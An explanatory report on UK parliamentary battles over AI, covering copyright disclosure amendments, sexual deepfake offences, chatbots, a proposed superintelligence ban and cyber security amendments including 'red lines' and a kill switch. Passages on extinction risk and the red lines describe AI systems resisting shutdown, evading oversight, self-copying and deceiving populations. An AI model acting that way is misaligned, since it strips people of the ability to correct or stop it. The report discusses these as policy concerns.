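| 12 May | Regulations making developers tell owners which works they had used | 272–125 | Rejected it, citing financial privilege |
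| 19 May | Regulations again, in a new draft | 287–118 | Rejected it, citing financial privilege |
| 2 June | A statement to the Commons and a draft bill, within three months of the government's report | 242–116 | Rejected it as unnecessary and inappropriate |
| 4 June | The 2 June text again | 221–116 | Offered the government's own amendments instead |
| 11 June | Berkeley's version: a public statement by developers who used works without a licence | No vote | None needed |

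On 2 June, Kidron summarised the early rejections in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). She said ministers had removed a full transparency regime with enforcement because it was too comprehensive, then removed a version that followed their own timetable and scope because it was too soon. She also reminded Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister, that in opposition Jones had hoped for "long-overdue copyright protection".

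Financial privilege did much to shape these drafts. The Commons could invoke it against any amendment that gave a regulator new work, because that work would cost public money, and did so twice in May. Kidron thought ministers had set a very low threshold for invoking it, and Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, by now in opposition, accused them of hiding behind process. To get past the objection, Kidron had to ask for less. By June her amendment no longer required any company to disclose anything, and only committed the government to publishing a draft bill that might require disclosure.

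This left her open to the opposite criticism, that her amendment was too weak. A minister asked MPs on 3 June what the point of transparency was if a company could refuse to comply and nobody enforced the requirement. The question was fair, but the government had used financial privilege against the stronger amendments. Lord Freyberg, an artist and crossbencher, answered that some companies would comply anyway, and that disclosure would stop them losing business to competitors who ignored the law.

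### The threat to the bill on 4 June

Until June, whenever the Commons rejected a Lords amendment to the bill, the Lords dropped it and sent back a new one. On 4 June Kidron asked peers to insist on the rejected amendment instead. If the Commons had then insisted on its rejection without offering an alternative, the bill would have been lost through "double insistence". The Parliament Acts could not have been used to pass it because it had begun in the Lords.

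In the debate, published by Parallel Parliament, Jones told peers they were being asked whether they wanted the entire bill to collapse. She said the bill would add £10 billion to the economy and save the health service 140,000 hours a year. It also contained new offences on sexual deepfakes, and help for coroners and bereaved parents that Kidron had campaigned for.

Kidron replied that the Commons could accept the amendment, offer something else or destroy the bill, and that the choice would be the government's. She had confirmed with the Public Bill Office, whose clerks advise members on drafting, that her motion could not bring the bill down by itself. She also promised to accept whatever the Commons did next. Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher, added that since 1997 fourteen bills that started in the Lords had gone through three or more such rounds.

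Kidron was right about the procedure. Her promise probably reassured some peers who disliked defying the elected House, but it also weakened her position, because ministers now knew that she would not press the issue again. Two Labour peers who agreed with her on copyright were already unwilling to continue the dispute. Lord Knight of Weymouth voted with the government on the issue for the first time that day because he feared losing the bill, though he said ministers had handled the matter "appallingly". Lord Brennan of Canton, a former MP, would not vote to send back an amendment that he thought everyone knew was inadequate.

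The Commons returned the amendments that Jones had offered a week earlier. On 11 June Berkeley tried a new approach, set out in the debate on Westminster Brief. His amendment would have changed the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act to make AI firms state publicly which protected works they used and how they got them, except for works they had licensed from the owner. Owners would have enforced the rule by suing, at no cost to the government, so financial privilege should not have applied.

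Berkeley said that training data had become a more important competitive advantage for AI firms than model design, which gives them a good reason to keep it secret. His amendment would have given them an incentive to buy licences, because firms that did so could have kept their data secret. But by then the Lords had spent nine and a half hours on the last four rounds, the Conservative front bench did not want another, and Kidron had given her word. Berkeley withdrew the amendment without a vote, saying that "enough probably is enough". The bill became law on 19 June.

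### The case for a disclosure duty

Kidron called AI companies' use of copyrighted work without permission theft, and so did most of her supporters. She argued that Britain's creative industries, worth £126 billion a year and employing 2.4 million people, consist largely of freelancers who rely on royalties in place of sick pay, holiday pay and a pension. Cashman told the minister that reassurances do not pay the rent. Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, reached the same conclusion because he believed in private property, and he thought the Lords was doing its duty on this occasion.

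The word "theft" goes further than the law supports, because copyright infringement is usually a civil matter and whether training infringes at all was in dispute. Kidron told peers there was no longer any argument about whether the law was uncertain. Two days later Jones said the law was "complex and disputed", and that a developer needs a licence to copy protected works in the UK unless an exception applies. Copying done abroad falls under the law of the country where it happens.

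The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains that Getty then lost on copyright in the High Court and went to the Court of Appeal. A disclosure duty would have given owners like Getty better evidence, but it would not have made training abroad unlawful in the UK. Kidron's first amendment tried to apply UK law to foreign training, but her later ones did not go so far.

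The better argument for disclosure was that owners would need to know who had used their work whatever ministers eventually decided about exceptions and licences, so it did not have to wait for that decision. Kidron also said that British AI companies had worked alongside her throughout. She had hosted a five-hour meeting at which they and creative firms discussed the technical problems, and she reported that there were many possible solutions and that the important thing was to change the incentives. If developers had to say what they used, more of them would pay for it, and smaller British firms could compete on the quality of licensed data.

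Her other main concern was delay. "Inaction is a powerful tool in politics," she told the House. She thought the government's process of reports, working groups and eventual legislation would take three years or more, and that developers would go on copying in the meantime.

### The government's reasons for refusing

Jones said repeatedly that ministers wanted transparency too. They objected to deciding on it before they had analysed the 11,500 responses to the consultation. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, did not want to legislate piecemeal, because disclosure, licensing, enforcement and any copyright exception all affect one another. A hasty disclosure rule might not fit the rules that followed. Jones said that Parliament had rushed laws through in previous sessions and then had to repeat the whole process.

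There was some sense in this, because a useful disclosure rule has to settle how much detail a developer must give. A songwriter can learn very little from a list of websites, while a list of every file might run to billions of entries. But most of these amendments left such details to regulations or a later bill. On 11 June a peer asked why ministers would not take a power to act later, which they need never use. Jones answered that their existing powers were sufficient. If so, ministers could have required disclosure as soon as they reached a decision, but they had still not done so by late 2026.

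Ministers also appealed to the authority of the elected House. Jones said the bill delivered manifesto commitments and that MPs had backed it four times. Clement-Jones replied that the bill was not itself a manifesto commitment, so the convention against blocking manifesto bills did not apply. He declared an interest as chair of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects money for writers. Several other supporters were authors, artists or performers, so they knew the subject well and had something to gain.

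### The technology companies and the United States

Lord Russell read out the companies' case on 4 June, with little sympathy for it. OpenAI wanted a broad copyright exemption and said Britain had a rare chance to become "the AI capital of Europe" if it avoided policy uncertainty. Google said copyright owners could already control the use of their work, and that "training on the open web must be free". It warned that excessive transparency requirements could hinder AI development and make Britain less competitive. It also suggested that owners who opted out should not necessarily expect payment if their work still appeared in training data.

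The economic part of this argument is serious. Developers can train their models elsewhere, so a strict British rule might drive away investment without protecting any British books. In Nesta's 2026 interview *How Andy Burnham can take back control from Big Tech*, Kidron answered that global companies prefer one set of rules and often follow the strictest, as she believes happened with her earlier code on children's data. That seems more likely for the design of an app than for the contents of a training set, which a company can keep in another country.

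Some peers suspected that ministers were really worried about how the United States would react. The US Vice-President, JD Vance, had said in February that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Lord Pannick, a crossbencher and barrister, asked Jones what weight the government had given to American concerns. She replied that the trade agreement with the United States included no side deals, which did not fully answer his question. Kidron told Nesta in 2026 that people in Parliament had said "Shh, don't upset the Americans!" She is not a neutral source, and no document has yet shown that American pressure decided the matter.

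### The campaign outside Parliament

Creative organisations had begun campaigning together as the Creative Rights in AI Coalition before the first vote. On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, national and regional newspapers carried the same front-page slogan, "Make It Fair". That day, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of near-silence recorded in empty studios. The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had left a job at Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, organised the album. Its track titles, read in order, formed a demand that the government not legalise music theft. Authors protested outside Meta's London office in April.

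In May more than 400 people from the arts and media, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, signed a letter to the prime minister supporting Kidron's amendment. Newspapers covered the dispute prominently, and their owners had a direct interest in the result because AI developers had copied their articles too.

The campaign's effect on votes is hard to measure. Kidron's majority rose from 19 in January to 147 on 12 May and 169 a week later, while the government's vote fell only from 126 to 118. Nearly all the change came from peers who had not voted in January and now voted with her. The publicity may well have persuaded them to vote, but by then the Commons had also rejected the Lords' changes, which tends to annoy peers whatever the subject. Some Labour peers abstained, and Kidron thanked them. In the Commons, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs supported her, but the government's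 majority was never in danger.

There are better signs of an effect on policy. Before the last rounds, Kyle expressed regret that the government had appeared to take a side too early by naming a preferred option. Jones then told peers that ministers had an open mind. Kidron said that the vast majority of the 11,500 responses came from creative companies and individuals, after a successful campaign by rights holders. After such a response, any government would have found it difficult to go ahead with the opt-out.

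### What the Act requires

The Act gave ministers nine months to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI. The report had to cover models developed outside the UK and contain proposals on subjects including transparency, licensing and enforcement. If neither document was ready after six months, the Secretary of State had to give Parliament a progress statement.

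Kidron's pressure led to some of these reporting requirements. The government's original text allowed twelve months for the reports and did not mention enforcement or foreign models. Her January amendment would have imposed duties on companies in both areas. The Act instead requires ministers to report on them, and it imposes no copyright duties on AI developers.

### The March 2026 report and what followed

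The government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed, and announced the same day that an opt-out was no longer its preferred option. This was the campaign's largest gain, though ministers did not choose a replacement. They found that the creative industries supported more transparency but disagreed on what developers should disclose and how. They concluded that they needed to do more work before settling on a long-term approach, and announced a review of how creators could control the use of their work online.

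A petition that spring asked for a legal duty close to the one Kidron had wanted, requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used in enough detail for creators to enforce their rights. It passed 10,000 signatures, which obliged the government to reply. In its reply of 27 August, published with Phelan in *Protect creators' rights*, the government said that ministers were still considering whether such a duty was appropriate, and that any requirement would have to be useful, workable and proportionate. For the moment they were looking at "best practice on input transparency", which means voluntary standards.

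On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister to ask which department now led on AI and copyright after Burnham's reorganisation of government. In the letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked when he would open a consultation on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. The government had planned the consultation for the summer. Baroness Benjamin and Brennan had raised the problem of digital replicas in June 2025. Benjamin, a former children's television presenter, told the House that a stranger in a supermarket had recognised her by her voice alone, and asked what would stop a company copying it for an advertisement.

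Labour peers have also continued to press the issue. In August, Keeley (2026) argued on behalf of musicians in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*. She now chairs the Communications and Digital Committee, which Stowell chaired in 2024.

### Kidron on how to win an amendment

Kidron published a book, *Users*, in June 2026. That November, she discussed legislating in *Taking on Big Tech*, an interview with the Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament. The interview covers how to build support, win amendments, and handle corporate lobbyists and reluctant ministers. She also asks how Parliament can make sure that regulators carry out a law as intended after it passes.

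Her other interviews and speeches show that she works with the clerks on drafting, brings in people from the industry she wants to regulate, and looks for allies in every party. She told Nesta that the government was "way behind" its own backbenchers on technology. She also needs pressure from outside, and Lovelace reports in *Big Tech could be brought to heel* that she called technology activism "a form of guerrilla warfare".

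Kidron says she lost in 2025 because companies had better access to ministers than anyone else and had persuaded them that only the technology industry understood technology. She thinks many of the people doing this lobbying believe what they say. She told Nesta that an employee of one of the largest AI companies once asked to see her. The employee said it was terrible that working there could get a person into any minister's office, when ministers should have been listening to Kidron.

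## Amendments on deepfakes, chatbots and dangerous AI systems, 2024–2026

While Kidron was losing her copyright votes, Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge used the same data bill to change the criminal law. She wanted to make it an offence to create a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image or video of a real person naked or in a sexual act.

### Baroness Owen and sexual deepfakes

The Online Safety Act 2023 had made it an offence in England and Wales to share such an image without the person's consent or to threaten to share it, but making one of an adult was still legal. A man could use a "nudification" app to remove a colleague's clothes in a holiday photograph, and the police could do nothing unless he shared the result or threatened to.

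The Conservative government had tried to close this gap in its Criminal Justice Bill, which fell at the 2024 election. Under that bill, prosecutors would have had to prove that the person who made the image wanted sexual gratification, or wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. Owen's private member's bill, introduced in September 2024, would have made it an offence to make the image without consent, or to ask someone else to make it, whatever the motive.

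Owen had the better of the argument over an intent test, because the woman in the picture is wronged in the same way whatever the motive. Motive is also hard to prove, since a defendant can always say he was joking. Someone who makes these images for money may want neither gratification nor anybody's distress, and would have had a defence under the Conservative version. The argument for an intent test is that the criminal law should be slow to punish people who meant no harm, especially over an image that nobody else may see.

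Peers debated Owen's bill on 13 December 2024, the same day as Clement-Jones's bill on public sector algorithms. Ministers would not support it but promised their own legislation. Owen then pursued the offence through amendments to the data bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act makes it an offence to create or request an intimate deepfake of an adult without that person's consent. Defendants have a defence if they reasonably believed that the person consented, or if they had a reasonable excuse.

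The Act passed in June 2025, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. By then users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused an outcry by producing sexualised images of real women on the social network X. The government went further in its Crime and Policing Bill, with a ban on nudification tools, and promised to make platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint.

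### Kidron on children and chatbots

Kidron thinks companies should have to make their products safe for children before releasing them, rather than leave parents to find the dangers. An amendment she won in 2018 led to the code on children's data, under which online services should give children high privacy settings by default. During the data bill's passage, she also proposed an offence aimed at AI models built to generate images of child sexual abuse. The government put an offence of this kind in the Crime and Policing Bill.

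Chatbots were harder to fit into the existing law. The Online Safety Act mainly regulates search engines and services where users see each other's posts. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, but one that only talks to a single user may fall outside the Act, even if that user is a child. Kidron tried to bring chatbots under the Act through the Crime and Policing Bill.

In February 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to close the loophole by making all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would cover a chatbot that produced abuse images or encouraged suicide. They would do much less about one that told a child it loved her and discouraged her from seeing her friends, because this may not break any criminal law. Rules on chatbot design, the approach Kidron took in the children's code, would address that problem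 more directly.

She also proposed in 2026, with the Conservative Baroness Morgan of Cotes and the Liberal Democrat Baroness Ludford, that regulators should be able to fine senior executives personally if their neglect or connivance led their company to break cyber security law. The clause would have applied to chief executives, directors and managers, and regulators would have had to hear their side before imposing a penalty.

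### Extinction risk and the proposed ban on superintelligence

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their main worry was losing control of AI. A system much better than people at planning might pursue a goal its developers never intended, and might prevent them from switching it off because it could not reach the goal once switched off. Two months later Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher and engineer, opened a Lords debate on the risks of advanced AI and how to regulate it.

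Some of the peers who have thought most about catastrophes are sceptical of this argument. Lord Rees of Ludlow, a former Astronomer Royal, co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. He has said he worries less about a takeover by superintelligent machines than about society's reliance on large, interconnected systems that could fail. In its 2024 report, Stowell's committee also said it thought wider fears of extinction were exaggerated.

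By 2026 a sizeable group in Parliament wanted to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

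The campaign group ControlAI published the letter. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. The peers who signed included Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service; Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland; Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister; and Baroness Benjamin, who had spoken in 2025 about AI copies of her voice. The signatories' experience of government makes them hard to dismiss as cranks, though few of them are experts on AI.

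The government said the bill was not the right approach. A ban would need a legal test for when a very capable model becomes superintelligent, and developers could avoid a purely British ban by working abroad. The signatories' request for an international agreement is a reasonable answer to the problem of developers working abroad, but not to the need for a legal test.

Sobel had introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but doesn't guarantee time to debate the bill afterwards. The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November. Such bills usually wait behind others on a Friday, and a single objection can stop one that MPs have not had time to debate. The bill had little chance without government support and had not become law by early December.

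### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill already before peers, gave them a better opportunity. It would update the 2018 regulations on the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that these organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72.

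The government introduced the bill in the Commons in November 2025, and it reached the Lords on 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In a debate on the bill, published by Westminster Brief, a minister called the regulations a targeted intervention and said, "We regulate only where we must." The peers' AI amendments would have made the bill much broader.

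### Bringing AI products into the bill

Kidron's simplest amendment would have added "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of digital services, next to search engines. Providers would have had to manage security risks and report incidents. Her note in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that in July she wanted to find out whether the bill already covered large language models and chatbots. By late August, Clement-Jones had added his name, and the question also covered AI agents.

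The amendment did not define an AI product, so it had the same weakness as the very wide definition in Holmes's bill. Small companies are normally exempt from these rules, but Kidron proposed removing the exemption for any provider that the data protection regulator or the AI Security Institute judged to pose a risk out of proportion to its size. This makes sense for AI, since a company with few employees can release a model that millions of people use.

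A second new clause, which Kidron tabled with Clement-Jones and the Conservative Baroness Harding of Winscombe, was far more demanding. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 26 August, AI providers covered by the bill would have had to show that their products could not cross certain "red lines". These included:

- evading human oversight or shutdown;
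- copying or improving itself, or acquiring computing power, without human direction and to a degree that put data at risk;
- carrying out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, or greatly speeding them up;
- helping hostile states or terrorists develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to attack such infrastructure;
- deceiving or manipulating populations on a large scale.

The AI Security Institute would have had to approve each product before anyone could offer it in Britain. This licensing system would have been strict, because it is much easier to show that a model can do something dangerous than to show that it cannot. Some leading models would probably have failed. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to its model Claude Mythos after saying that the model had found thousands of security flaws, and a model that can find flaws so quickly could also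 help an attacker.

The drafting also needed work. One line prohibited AI products from "resisting any action" that compromises data or services. Read literally, this would have banned AI that defends a network against hackers. The wording seems to come from the usual legal definition of cyber security, which is the ability to resist such actions.

Clement-Jones also proposed a more moderate clause. It would have let the Institute set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect those systems, and order companies to fix, restrict or suspend any that failed. The Institute could have used these powers only where a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential activities. Ministers would have decided which systems counted as frontier AI, for example by the amount of computing power used in training. This was the most practical of the peers' proposals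 because it would have given an existing body of experts the legal powers it lacks, without requiring every company to prove that its product could never be dangerous.

### The proposed emergency shutdown power

A proposed "kill switch" attracted the most attention. Sobel had first tabled it in the Commons, with 11 other MPs from several parties and the support of ControlAI. MPs did not vote on it when they completed the bill on 16 June, but Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that they rejected an amendment on hostile states by 258 to 151 and one on sharing information with overseas prosecutors by 246 to 162.

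Clement-Jones, Kidron and Harding brought a revised version to the Lords. It would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or a widely used AI system. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Someone or something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer system.
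2. An AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
3. The result was a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

The minister alone would have made the decision, and would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres and AI providers would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. Failing to make these preparations would have been a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. After a shutdown, data centres and providers would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. A company could have asked the High Court to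 cancel requirements imposed on it or award compensation.

Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) placed these duties only on data centre operators and specified no penalty. The Lords version also covered AI providers, which matters because a company can run a popular model on rented computers in several countries.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued that Britain was not truly sovereign over AI if it could not "pull the plug". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports his two examples, criminals using British data centres for cyberattacks and a developer building superintelligence in Britain. The power would have suited the first case well. But neither version allowed ministers to act on a model's capabilities alone, so the power would not have covered the second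 case until the AI had already helped to compromise a computer system. That could be too late if superintelligence is as dangerous as Miotti believes.

The most common objection was that many of the systems Britain uses run abroad. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported the government's rejection of the kill switch on 14 September and took its title from a warning about AI created in the United States. Under the Lords version, a minister could have ordered an American company to stop serving British users. But British officials could not have entered a data centre in Virginia to enforce the order, so an attack launched from there would have continued.

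This limits the power's value, but it could still be useful because some dangerous systems may well run in Britain. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the related argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Kidron had also tabled an amendment that would have required a digital sovereignty strategy covering dependence on foreign suppliers. It listed the unlicensed use of British data to train AI among the risks, which brought her copyright campaign into a cyber security bill.

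A shutdown could also do serious damage, because the same data centre may host a hospital's records and a bank's payments. Yet the clause did not require the minister to decide that a shutdown was necessary and proportionate. The government's separate powers over risky suppliers did include that test, in amendments listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). Those powers would let ministers order essential services to stop using a supplier's products, wherever the supplier was based. They offer some protection against foreign AI, though only by restricting its British customers.

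Peers discussed the bill in Grand Committee in early September. Members do not vote there, so an amendment can succeed only if nobody objects. Peers mainly use the stage to get answers from ministers before any votes at report stage.

### The government's amendment of 19 October

Five weeks after rejecting the kill switch, the government tabled its own AI clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and put the details in secondary legislation, which Parliament can approve or reject but normally cannot amend.

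The clause was closest to Clement-Jones's proposal for the Institute and to one by Harding, who had led the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015. Harding wanted organisations covered by the bill to report near misses within 72 hours. The government said the clause was meant to help people learn from incidents, whereas the red lines clause would have required approval before release and the kill switch would have stopped a system during an emergency.

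Its reach was nevertheless wide. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their products. A narrower clause would have missed most of the important developers, which are foreign. That breadth is harder to defend because so much depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write. Clement-Jones had already objected to other parts of the bill that let ministers change the law by regulation, although his own kill switch also relied on regulations.

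The timing made scrutiny harder. The clause appeared eleven months after the bill, when MPs had finished their line-by-line examination and the Lords had held its Grand Committee. MPs could consider it only alongside the other Lords amendments, in the bill's last stage.

The Lords National Resilience Committee said on 16 November that the government "appears complacent" about threats including cyberattacks from Russia, China and Iran. It wanted cyber security regulation to cover more organisations, and it wanted regulators to have the resources to enforce it, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). That month, the Commons business committee called for a regulator with the power to halt AI models, which is close to what Clement-Jones had wanted for the Institute.

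MPs considered the Lords amendments on 24 November and rejected a proposed change to one of them, Lords Amendment 33, by 278 votes to 93. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) shows that almost all supporters of the change were Conservatives. The Commons also made its own amendments, which peers were due to consider on 7 December, so the bill was not yet law in early December.
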